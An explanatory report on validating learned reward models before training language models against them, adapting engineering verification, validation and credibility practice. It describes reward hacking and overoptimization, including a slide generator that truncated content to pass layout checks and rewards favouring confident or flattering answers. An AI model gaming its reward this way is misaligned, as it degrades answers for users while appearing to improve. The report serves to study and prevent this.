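# Validating learned reward models before they are optimized against

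## What is a reward model, and why examine it before training against it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model meant to score responses by how good people would judge them to be. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, fit a reward model to a collection of human judgements, then use its scores in place of human judgements to train a second model, the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces its standard form to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

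Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain why text generation needs a learned reward. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can train on wins and losses. Writing text has much of the same structure, where the position is the text so far and a move adds the next token (a word or a piece of one). But nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so the reward has to come from data about what people think. People can often tell which of two summaries is better even when they could not write a good one themselves.

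Since the scores replace human judgement throughout training, a developer has reason to ask what evidence supports them before training starts.

### From comparisons to scores

The first step in building a reward model is to collect comparisons. A worker sees a prompt and two responses, and marks the better one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes how OpenAI used such comparisons to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A reward model learned to predict the labelers' preferences and then scored the language model's answers. Human comparisons are still in use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve its models.

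The second step turns comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score that the reward model gives response $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose $A$ scores 2.0 and $B$ scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$ is about 0.77, so the reward model predicts that people will choose $A$ about 77 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5.

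Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from people's choices. In the designs that *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces back to InstructGPT, the reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. For each comparison in the data, the developer computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.26 if the person chose $A$ and 1.46 if the person chose $B$. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average penalty.

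The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 10 to both scores leaves the prediction at 77 percent. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not establish how scores on different prompts relate. A wide gap also does not necessarily mean a large difference in quality. The gap depends on how consistently people prefer one response, so it will be wide if nearly everyone notices a slight improvement and narrower if only 70 percent of people notice a large one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe that uses this kind of reward model, warns that the scores are unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score does not always go with a better response.

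### Optimizing against the scores

In the third step the developer starts from an existing language model, the reference policy, and trains a copy of it to earn high scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which in slightly rearranged form reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

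Here $\pi$ is the policy under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of prompts and $y$ a response. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per nat.

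A small example shows how strongly $\beta$ affects the policy. Suppose the reference policy has only the responses $A$ and $B$ from above and gives each half the time. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, it gives $A$ 77 percent of the time, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of $A$ become $e^{12}$, about 163,000 to one, at a divergence of 0.69 nats. The policy then almost never produces $B$, even though the reward model predicts that nearly a quarter of people would prefer it.

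Recent training runs often use a small KL penalty or none. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, reports a coefficient of 0.001 in the final stage. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports runs with no KL penalty. Other things, such as short runs and small parameter updates, still keep a policy near its starting point. But many policies now train under a weaker constraint than the textbook objective suggests, so it matters more that the reward is right.

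The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N, which involves no training. A developer draws N responses to the same prompt from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use the method to select training data. *GLM-5* (2026), another technical report on an open model, describes doing this for a model that generates presentation slides. The model was trained on the best of several independently generated candidates, though the rewards were mostly rules about layout.

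Best-of-N also shows how optimization magnifies a fault. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses has a quirk that people dislike but that the reward model scores above everything else. Someone reading single responses will see the quirk 0.1 percent of the time. Best-of-N with the same reward model will select a response with the quirk for 1.6 percent of prompts when N = 16, and for 63 percent when N = 1,000. The fault would barely affect the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, since only about one pair in 500 would contain the quirk.

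Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their account, high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as an authoritative tone can dominate the score. Reinforcement learning can move further towards such text than best-of-N, because each round starts from a policy that earlier rounds have already changed. Researchers have measured how quality changes as the score rises, and the size of the effect varies with the reward model and the optimization method.

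### Which rewards are at issue

Developers in 2026 use learned rewards mainly where no program can check the answer. Beam's developers collected human ratings of overall quality and of attributes such as clarity, tone and focus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026). They fitted a reward model to these ratings and trained their language model against it on general-knowledge and advice questions, to make it more helpful in open-ended conversation. GLM-5's developers applied learned rewards to writing, role-playing and translation, among other tasks.

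Beam uses a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses one that reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks the pair. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning to reproduce the rankings in preference data. The version in *Step 3.5 Flash* compares each response with a fixed reference response and estimates how likely the response is to win. The developers convert that estimate into a win rate using the Bradley-Terry formula, which older reward models also use.

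Generative reward models are popular, but the evidence that they are safer to optimize against is mixed. The Nemotron 3 Nano team cites several studies in which generative models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models. *GLM-5* reports that they are harder for a policy to exploit than models that output only a number, but that their scores vary more when the same response is scored again. GLM-5's developers combined both kinds with rule-based rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping number-only models altogether, while Rufus-Air's developers relied on one.

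In this report, "reward model" covers all of these, as well as a language model that judges responses by written instructions. Many such judges use a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt at hand. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ its weight. A rubric is in part an explicit specification, but when a language model decides whether a response meets each criterion, the reward inherits that model's errors, even if the criteria are carefully written.

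A grader written as an ordinary program, such as a unit test for code or a check against a known numerical answer, has no learned parameters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. It is only as reliable as its rule is correct and complete. Policies exploit these graders too. For example, GLM-5's slide generator learned to cut off overlong content to satisfy layout measurements. But an engineer can read a faulty rule and rewrite it, and the GLM-5 team repaired its slide renderer. A reward model with billions of parameters has no readable rule, so evidence about it has to come from its behaviour. Program graders appear below only for contrast. This report also excludes direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preferred and rejected answers and has no separate reward model to test.

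### Why not just test the finished model?

Examining the reward model separately is useful even though every developer tests the finished model, partly because of the scale of training. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, each round of generation for human-preference tasks covered 512 prompts with 8 responses each. That makes 4,096 scores per round, and people cannot review more than a small sample of them. A fault in the reward affects the policy's training through each of those scores and can shape how the policy answers prompts that no test includes.

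The cause of a bad result in the finished model is also hard to identify. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the training algorithm, the choice of data and the way the developer samples responses. When GLM-5's developers used certain versions of a low-level sorting operation that did not always return the same result for the same input, performance collapsed after a few steps of reinforcement learning, for reasons unrelated to the reward. A developer who has already examined the reward can rule it in or out as the cause much sooner.

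Faults in the reward are also harder to fix after training, because the developer has to repair the reward and repeat the run, and other work may already depend on the result. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained more than ten specialist models and merged them into one, so a bad reward for one specialist could mean training that specialist again and redoing the merger. Developers also reuse reward models from other projects. Rufus-Air's team trained against an open reward model that others had built, without collecting new human labels, so the project would have inherited any fault in it.

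The final test may even share the reward model's errors. Beam's developers used human preference labels to fit both the reward model and the automated judge that scores models in their in-house "arena". If the annotators overrated answers with a confident tone, the reward model and the judge would tend to overrate them too, and training could raise both the reward and the arena score without improving the answers.

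Examining a reward model in advance is still not enough. A policy can fail for reasons unrelated to its reward, and where a full training run costs little, training a model and examining the result may be the most informative test available. The harder problem is that a test can cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible responses that are ten tokens long. Pan and colleagues also stress that a policy in training moves steadily away from the responses its reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the reward also changes during training because the same network serves as policy and judge and is updated in both roles. A test done beforehand therefore covers only the judge's starting state.

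Beam's developers report that training steadily improved conversation, given a reward model "strong enough to accurately rank rollouts and resist reward-hacking". Rollouts are the responses that a policy generates during training. Developers can estimate ranking accuracy in advance on existing responses, but resistance to reward hacking depends on responses that nobody has seen until a policy begins to produce them.

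## What do engineers mean by verification, validation and credibility?

Engineers who rely on computer simulations have faced a similar problem for decades. They simulate because a real test is too expensive or impossible, so they often have no measurements for the cases they care about most. They can't burn down a high-rise office building to check a model of how fire spreads, or wreck a full-size nuclear containment building to check a model of its failure. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, gives both examples. Its vocabulary carries over to reward models reasonably well, with some important exceptions.

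### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between a conceptual model and a computerized model. The conceptual model is the mathematical description of a physical system, which in computational physics consists mainly of equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. The computerized model is the program that solves those equations. Verification, in the definition that Oberkampf and colleagues use, aims to establish that the program "accurately represents the developer's conceptual description of the model", including its solution. Validation measures how far the model is "an accurate representation of the real world", given its intended use.

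Patrick Roache, a consultant in fluid dynamics, defines verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations" in *Verification of Codes and Calculations* (1998). In his example, a program that treats air as incompressible may solve its equations perfectly and still be useless for a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20. The program has passed verification, and the fault lies with whoever applied those equations to that problem.

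Engineers can verify a program without a laboratory. They run it on simplified problems with known exact solutions, then refine the grid on which it calculates and check that the error shrinks at the mathematically predicted rate. Validation always requires observations, which are called the referent below, though medical-device engineers call them the "comparator".

Verification comes first because errors can cancel. Oberkampf and colleagues describe an exercise in which many programs simulated the same NASA compressor rotor without access to the measured results. The programs' figures for overall efficiency varied by only about 2 percent either way, but programs with the same accuracy had very different combinations of errors. Efficiency depends on a ratio involving average pressure and average temperature, so a program that underestimated both could give the same answer as one that overestimated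 both. A reward model's accuracy over a whole test set is also a single figure that can hide offsetting errors.

The referent has errors too, so a validation test has to estimate the uncertainty in both the model and the referent. At a workshop on aircraft drag, participants presented 35 simulations of the same wing and body. Even after the organizers excluded outliers, the results had a standard deviation of 21 drag counts, where one count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient. Engineers believed the wind-tunnel measurements were accurate to 4 counts, which was precise enough to show that many of the simulations were wrong. If the simulations had differed by only 2 or 3 counts, those measurements could not have shown which was best.

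### Fitting, error and uncertainty

Engineers call adjusting a model's parameters to match data "calibration". Machine-learning researchers use that word for probabilities that match observed frequencies, so "fitting" is clearer here. Roache (2008), in *Validation*, insists that fitting is not validation. An engineer who tunes a model until it reproduces a measured pressure can't then use that measurement to show that the model works. Validation requires data that played no part in the tuning. Oberkampf and colleagues value a correct prediction made before a test far more than agreement reached afterwards: "Predictive accuracy is gold, while posttest consistency is merely brass at best".

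Held-out data can stop being an independent test of a model. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes a common practice among groundwater modellers, who fitted a model to one part of their data and tested it on the rest. The test usually went badly, so they adjusted the parameters again, which turned the second part into fitting data as well. A developer who tries twenty reward models on the same held-out comparisons and keeps the best one makes a milder form of this mistake.

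Oberkampf and colleagues also distinguish error from uncertainty. An error is a deficiency that someone could recognize by examining the work. Some errors are deliberate, such as rounding numbers or simplifying the physics, and engineers can often estimate their size. Others are blunders, such as programming mistakes, and engineers have no straightforward way to bound the harm they do. Uncertainty can be aleatory, which means natural variation, such as differences between manufactured parts, or epistemic, which means ignorance and shrinks as people learn more.

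All of these occur in reward models. A script that swaps some of the labels in the training data causes an error. When two competent raters choose differently between the same two answers, some of the difference is aleatory. If no rater has judged a certain style of answer, uncertainty about whether the reward model scores it correctly is epistemic. Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of chance disagreement, but not the uncertainty about a style that nobody has judged.

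### Where the evidence applies

A validation result records how accurate a model was on the cases tested, and anything beyond those cases is an inference. Oberkampf and colleagues therefore define a validation domain, the region in which tests have shown satisfactory agreement and engineers are confident that the model captures the relevant physics. The application domain is the region in which they need predictions. The dimensions of these regions might be, for example, the speed of a car in a crash and the complexity of the structure.

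In most engineering design, according to Oberkampf and colleagues, the validation domain completely covers the application domain. Partial overlap is less common, and their examples are crashes involving new car structures, the entry of a probe into another planet's atmosphere, and new designs for deep-water oil platforms. For many high-consequence systems the two domains do not overlap, because nobody can run a closely related experiment. An engineer assessing how a nuclear reactor would behave during a failure, or a waste repository over its lifetime, has to extrapolate a long way, and most of the uncertainty is epistemic. Oberkampf and colleagues think that such an inference needs both physics and statistics, and they doubt that a good fit to existing data is even a starting point.

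Distance from the validation domain is hard to define. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (US National Research Council, 2012) illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. Engineers drop a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 metres, and use the fall times to fit a model of gravity and air resistance. They want to predict how long a softball will take to fall 100 metres. The height is clearly outside the tested range, but it is harder to say whether the softball is. Its radius and density lie between those of the tested balls, which suggests that the model should apply. But its surface also differs in smoothness, which affects air resistance and is not in the model. A cautious engineer would trust the model only for the three tested balls. How to adjust a prediction for this kind of extrapolation was an open question in 2012.

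Text varies in far more ways than a ball does. A new response may resemble the tested ones in length, topic and reading level but differ in a feature the tester never thought to record.

The amount of optimization also affects the overlap. Best-of-4 sampling on familiar prompts gives nearly complete overlap, because a developer can sample from the reference policy in advance and ask people to judge the results. A long reinforcement-learning run with a weak KL penalty may leave little overlap by the end.

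Oberkampf and colleagues consider knowing where a model is questionable about as important as knowing where it is acceptable. They recommend running some experiments just outside the presumed boundary of the acceptable region, where the engineer expects the model to be too inaccurate for the intended use. These experiments help locate the boundary and show how quickly accuracy declines beyond it.

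### Does "validated" mean "good enough"?

Engineers disagree about whether validation includes deciding if a model is adequate for its application. Oberkampf and colleagues took their definition of validation from the US Department of Defense, whose modellers, as they understand it, regard validation as making that decision. Oberkampf and colleagues limit it to measuring the agreement between model and experiment. The National Research Council is closer to the Department's view. It defines validation as assessing whether reality lies within some tolerance of the prediction, where the intended use determines the tolerance.

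Oberkampf and colleagues give two reasons for the narrower meaning. First, if validation included adequacy, a researcher who compared a model with an experiment could not claim to have validated it without knowing the application and its requirements. Second, those requirements are often vague. A company may know how accurate its predictions for a whole aircraft must be without knowing how accurate a model of one component must be.

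Roache agrees, noting that a 5 percent discrepancy may be acceptable in one project and not in another. He also admits that participants in the debate, including him, have changed sides. A drawback of the narrow meaning is that outsiders tend to take "validated" to mean "approved", and Roache warns against using the word for a model that is clearly unsatisfactory for any reasonable purpose.

For reward models, the narrow meaning is more useful because developers often train against reward models that others have built, as Rufus-Air's team did. The builder can report how closely the model's scores agree with human judgement on stated kinds of prompts, but cannot know how hard another team will optimize against it. That team has to decide whether the agreement is close enough for its own training run.

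### Judging credibility for a stated use

Two documents on medical devices turn these ideas into a procedure. The first is a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). Under it, a model needs more credibility the more a decision relies on it and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this standard in its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. In a January 2024 webinar on the guidance, the FDA's Pras Pathmanathan defined credibility as trust in a model's predictive capability, based on all the available evidence.

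Engineers start with a question of interest about the real world, not about the model. Pathmanathan's example is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading its makers anticipate. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. Engineers then write down the context of use: what the model represents, how its output will help answer the question, and what other evidence they will use.

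The developer assesses model risk from the context of use. Model risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. For example, a simulation of a patient's heart has fairly low influence if a doctor weighs the result alongside other tests, but high influence if the result alone determines the treatment.

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows how the same model can carry different risks in different contexts of use. The model simulated the bending of titanium plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. In one context of use, the simulation was the only evidence on whether extra screw holes would weaken a plate. In the other, it supplemented physical tests of plates with a new shape. A wrong answer would have moderately serious consequences in both cases, since a failed plate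 can injure the patient or require another operation. But the model's influence was high in the first case and medium in the second, so the first carried more risk.

Model risk determines how thorough the evidence should be. The ASME standard divides the work into credibility factors, each with a scale of increasing rigour. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the committee that drafted the standard, gives the scale for comparing outputs as an example. At the lowest level, an engineer compares simulation and experiment by eye. At the second, the engineer calculates the differences. The third level adds the uncertainty in either the simulation or the experiment, and the fourth includes both uncertainties.

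Park and Lee graded 23 such factors. The simulation came within 5 percent of the physical test results, and it predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2 percent. But they tested plates under only one condition, which earns the lowest grade for that factor, and they did not physically test the plates with extra holes. They assigned the grades by professional judgement, as the standard allows. Grading is useful here mainly because it shows readers exactly where the evidence is limited.

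Another group of factors concerns applicability, meaning how relevant the tests are to the context of use. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe two possible gaps. The test conditions may differ from the conditions of use, and the quantity engineers can measure may differ from the one they care about. For example, engineers may validate a model of how bone changes around a hip implant by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a laboratory bench, although the model is meant to predict what happens in living patients over time. Similarly, a rater's quick choice between two answers stands in for whether an answer later proves useful.

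The FDA recommends judging twice whether the evidence is adequate. Before the tests, the developer explains why the planned evidence would be sufficient for this use and level of risk, and can ask the agency for comments. After the tests, the developer judges whether the evidence obtained is sufficient. If some results miss their targets, the developer may still argue that the model is good enough, but has to give reasons, and anyone can compare those reasons with the original plan. According to the ASME slides, a developer who cannot carry out the plan may need to redefine the context of use. Giving the model a smaller role lowers the risk and so the amount of evidence required.

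The 2023 guidance applies to models built on physics or other first principles, so it does not cover reward models. Pathmanathan said explicitly that machine learning is out of scope. In January 2025 the FDA issued a draft guidance on AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products. The draft keeps the question of interest, the context of use and model risk, but it covers evidence about medicines, so it does not apply to a reward for training a chatbot either.

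### The objection that validation is impossible

Oreskes and colleagues reject this vocabulary. They argue that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every relevant element is fixed and known. Models of nature are never closed. For example, a groundwater model needs values for the porosity of rock across a region, but geologists have measured it in only a few places, and those measurements rest on assumptions.

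A successful prediction does not prove that a model is true, because different models can fit the same observations. Inferring that a model is true from its successful predictions is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. If a friend says she will stay at home when it rains, finding her at home does not prove that it is raining. Agreement with observations can make a model more probable, especially when the observations are numerous and varied, but confirmation is always a matter of degree. Oreskes and colleagues would replace "validated" with neutral descriptions of performance, such as "good" or "poor". In 1994 they expected their argument to apply to many artificial intelligence models too.

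They also cite practical evidence from a review of five studies that checked groundwater models' predictions years later against what had happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, either because the underlying picture of the system was wrong or because conditions had changed in ways the modellers did not foresee.

Roache replied that the critics "clearly have no intuitive concept of error tolerance, or of range of applicability". In his view, "validation" is a technical term whose dictionary meaning is irrelevant. An engineer who calls a simulation validated means that it agreed with experiments to within a stated error over a stated range, which does not require absolute truth.

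The reply answers the logical objection. Oberkampf and colleagues accept the objection's premise, writing that experiments can disprove a model of physics but never prove it correct. But a stated range helps only while the model is used within it, and the failed groundwater forecasts concerned the future. The two sides hold similar views on such predictions. Oreskes and colleagues want modellers to state the limits of a model's agreement with the world, and Oberkampf and colleagues draw those limits as the boundary of the validation domain.

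Several reward models can also fit the same data. Suppose that in every test comparison the correct answer also sounds more confident. A reward model that rewards correctness and one that rewards confidence will both score 100 percent. Their scores will diverge once a policy starts producing confident mistakes.

### From simulations to reward models

The table pairs each engineering concept with a counterpart for reward models. The right-hand column is an adaptation, since neither ASME nor the FDA wrote with reward models in mind.

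| Concept | For a simulation | For a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual model | Equations and boundary conditions | A specification of what the score should reflect, including the instructions to raters |
| Verification | Comparing the program's output with exact solutions | Checking that the data, code and training follow the specification |
| Fitting | Tuning uncertain parameters to match measurements | Training on human judgements |
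| Referent | Laboratory or field measurements | Independent human judgements or real outcomes |
| Validation | Comparing predictions with new measurements | Measuring how closely scores agree with the referent on new prompts and responses |
| Validation domain | Conditions in which tests have shown adequate agreement | Prompts and responses on which tests have shown adequate agreement |
| Application domain | Conditions for which engineers need predictions | Prompts and responses on which training will rely on the score, including those the policy reaches later |
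| Question of interest | Will the implant resist fatigue fracture? | Will training against this reward improve the policy's advice? |
| Context of use | The simulation's role beside other evidence | Which policy, how much optimization and which other safeguards |
| Model risk | Influence on the decision, and harm if it is wrong | Influence on the policy, and harm if the reward is wrong |
| Credibility | Trust in the predictions for this use | Trust that higher scores will mean better responses in this training run |
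| Adequacy | A decision that the evidence is sufficient | A decision to start training or to change the plan |

The comparison fails in three places. One is that a reward model has no governing equations. Conservation of energy also holds outside the tested range, so engineers have a reason to trust some extrapolations. The Bradley-Terry formula relates scores to choices but contains no theory of what makes an answer good. Everything a reward model has learned about quality comes from fitting, and Oberkampf and colleagues trust that basis for extrapolation least.

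No instrument measures the true quality of an answer. A wind tunnel has a known margin of error, and engineers can check it against other wind tunnels. Researchers can check human raters against each other, but the raters may all make the same mistake, such as preferring a fluent answer whose error none of them notices. Adding similar raters makes the average rating more stable but doesn't correct a bias they share.

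Finally, training pushes the policy towards the reward model's errors. The policy moves towards overrated responses, which the reward model scores far above what the referent supports, so the application domain can shift towards the places where the reward model is most wrong. The wind load on a bridge, by contrast, does not depend on whether the simulation handled it correctly.

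## What use is the reward being approved for?

The same reward model can work well in one training run and badly in another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts and examined how their scores related to later results. Benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results well. It was helpful but insufficient for predicting the results of reinforcement learning, because those also depended on the policy. The trained policy could turn out much worse when it and the reward model came from different lines of base model, even if the reward model had a top score.

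*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason. It shows, in a simplified model of training, that the effect of a reward error depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm. If the starting policy almost never writes a certain response, a wrong score for it makes little difference over a limited amount of training. The same error could do harm if the policy starts out writing that response often. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because a policy may otherwise settle on that response and stop improving. Adjusting accuracy for how harmful each error was likely to be usually made it a better predictor of real training results, though sometimes still a weak one.

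"This reward model is valid" is therefore an incomplete claim. A developer can validate a reward only for a stated use.

### Selecting with a score and training on it

The clearest account of how the evidence should differ between uses comes from robotics. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 "verifiers", its term for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, including human judges. Developers may use the same verifier to choose training data, rank policies or actions, supply a training reward, or block a dangerous action while the robot is moving. The survey considers average accuracy sufficient for choosing data, if developers count false positives and false negatives separately, and for ranking, if they check calibration. In both uses, the robot produced the candidates without access to the score, so errors tend to average out. A training reward needs "no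 exploitable region", because even one rare kind of wrongly high score can ruin the reward if training finds it.

Best-of-N selection falls between these cases. It ranks responses but keeps only the one with the highest score, so a large N also favors responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. The developer can still test it directly, for example by asking people to judge the reward model's picks from sets of 16 responses. To test a reward model that filters training data, people should instead judge a sample of everything that passes the filter and some of what it rejects.

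No sample from the reference policy is enough to approve a reward model for reinforcement learning. If people check 3,000 random responses and find none that the reward model overrates, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of overrated responses is below 1 in 1,000. But at 1 in 1,000, a training round of 4,096 responses, the size used for *Step 3.5 Flash*, would contain about four overrated responses, and training would make responses like them more common.

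*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a case in which better accuracy did not carry over to training. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model to check mathematical answers, which raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. After long training with the improved checker, the reward surged, but the policy scored little better on mathematics benchmarks than one trained with a rule-based checker.

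Nobody can prove that a reward model has no exploitable region. Wan and colleagues found that robotics researchers had yet to measure how well learned verifiers withstand this kind of search. A more practical requirement is that the policy cannot reach such a region within the planned amount of training. Gupta and Joshi (2026) support this requirement in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. They concluded that the outcome depends more on whether a policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. A developer can't judge whether an error is exploitable without knowing which policy will train against the reward and for how long.

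### The context-of-use statement

Medical-device engineers write down a model's context of use before they test it. In reinforcement learning, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) similarly proposed that developers document what a system will optimize before they train it, in contrast to "model cards", which describe finished models. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supplied a template that includes the system's owner, the dates when the reward will be in use, and the reason for using reinforcement learning at all.

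A statement for a reward model needs more detail about the training run. The table adapts the engineers' format to a helpfulness reward for an assistant that answers consumers' questions about medicines. **The example is illustrative, and all its details are invented.**

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | Will training against this reward make answers about medicines more useful to consumers without making them less accurate? |
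| Quality rewarded | How useful a pharmacist would judge the answer to be for the person asking, treating a false statement or a missing warning as a serious fault |
| Prompts | Conversations of up to five turns about the uses, ordinary doses, side effects and interactions of common medicines; no questions about children's doses, pregnancy or suspected overdose, which a separate system handles |
| Languages and users | English and Spanish; adults in the United States without medical training |
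| Starting policy | One named version of the assistant, already trained to follow instructions |
| Optimizer and KL budget | Reinforcement learning with 8 responses per prompt, stopping after 400 steps or at 10 nats from the reference policy, whichever comes first |
| Other rewards and weights | Helpfulness 0.6; agreement with official drug labels 0.3; readable format 0.1 |
| Checks after training | Pharmacists compare answers from the old and new policies without knowing which is which; a separate team looks for dangerous advice; a small group of users gets the new version first |

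"Helpfulness" alone would be too vague to test, because one rater might prefer a quick answer and another a thorough one, and both would be following instructions. Naming the pharmacist's judgement also specifies the referent, which is the standard the reward is checked against.

The prompts matter too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during policy training, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other material may be misleading. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the reward model with the best average chose the right response out of four for 97 percent of safety prompts, but for only 66 percent of prompts with precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

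Languages need separate evidence for the same reason. If pharmacists have judged only English answers, the developer should collect Spanish judgements or remove Spanish from the statement. A developer can test reward models for a particular group of users by repeating the comparison in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) for that group. The paper ranked 20 reward models by benchmark score, ranked them again by the quality of the responses they selected from sets of 16, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

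The KL budget shows how much optimization a test needs to cover. Best-of-16 selection moves a policy at most $\ln 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8 nats, from where it started. A budget of 10 nats allows much stronger optimization, so a good best-of-16 result would cover only the early part of the run.

The learned reward can have more influence than its weight of 0.6 suggests. Suppose that all eight responses to a prompt agree with the drug label and are easy to read. The two other rewards then add the same 0.4 to every response. If the training method compares responses to the same prompt, as many now do, the helpfulness score alone determines which ones become more likely. This will happen on more prompts as the policy improves.

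The checks after training need evidence that doesn't come from the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against automatic checkers, illustrates this with three rules for which responses were truly correct. All three fitted the same training record, but true correctness changed differently during training under each, so a rising reward curve could not show which change was real.

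Engineers do not always write such statements well themselves. In *General Concepts for Experimental Validation of ASCI Code Applications*, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf (2002) graded a Sandia project about how foam breaks down under heat. The project earned 32 of 102 possible points, and its team had set no criteria for success or failure.

### Which behaviours matter most?

A statement of use doesn't show where to spend a limited testing budget, so engineers use a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table, first developed to assess the safety of nuclear reactors. They list the physical phenomena that affect the application, rank them by importance, and record how good the current model and evidence are for each.

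Trucano and colleagues suggest rating the importance of a phenomenon as high, medium, low or uncertain, and the evidence as adequate, incomplete or inadequate. An "uncertain" rating counts as "high" until someone investigates. A phenomenon of high importance needs adequate evidence, while incomplete evidence may be enough for one of medium importance.

For a reward model, behaviours can replace physical phenomena. Besides *RewardBench 2*, two sources help with the evidence ratings. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings on reward models' biases, including a preference for overconfident answers and for agreement with the user. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on pairs of responses that differed in one feature. The gap between them exceeded 50 percent for vagueness and jargon and was also substantial for length and flattery,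 but was only about 15 percent for structured formatting.

The next table continues the medicines example. It assumes the developer starts with a general-purpose reward model and has not yet tested it on questions about medicines. The ratings are illustrative judgements.

| Behaviour | What the reward has to get right | Importance | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A false dose scores below a true one, however fluent the answer | High | Incomplete: the best overall model in *RewardBench 2* found the accurate answer out of four 85 percent of the time, on general questions |
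| Admitted uncertainty | "That depends on your other medicines" scores above a confident guess | High | Inadequate: known bias towards overconfidence |
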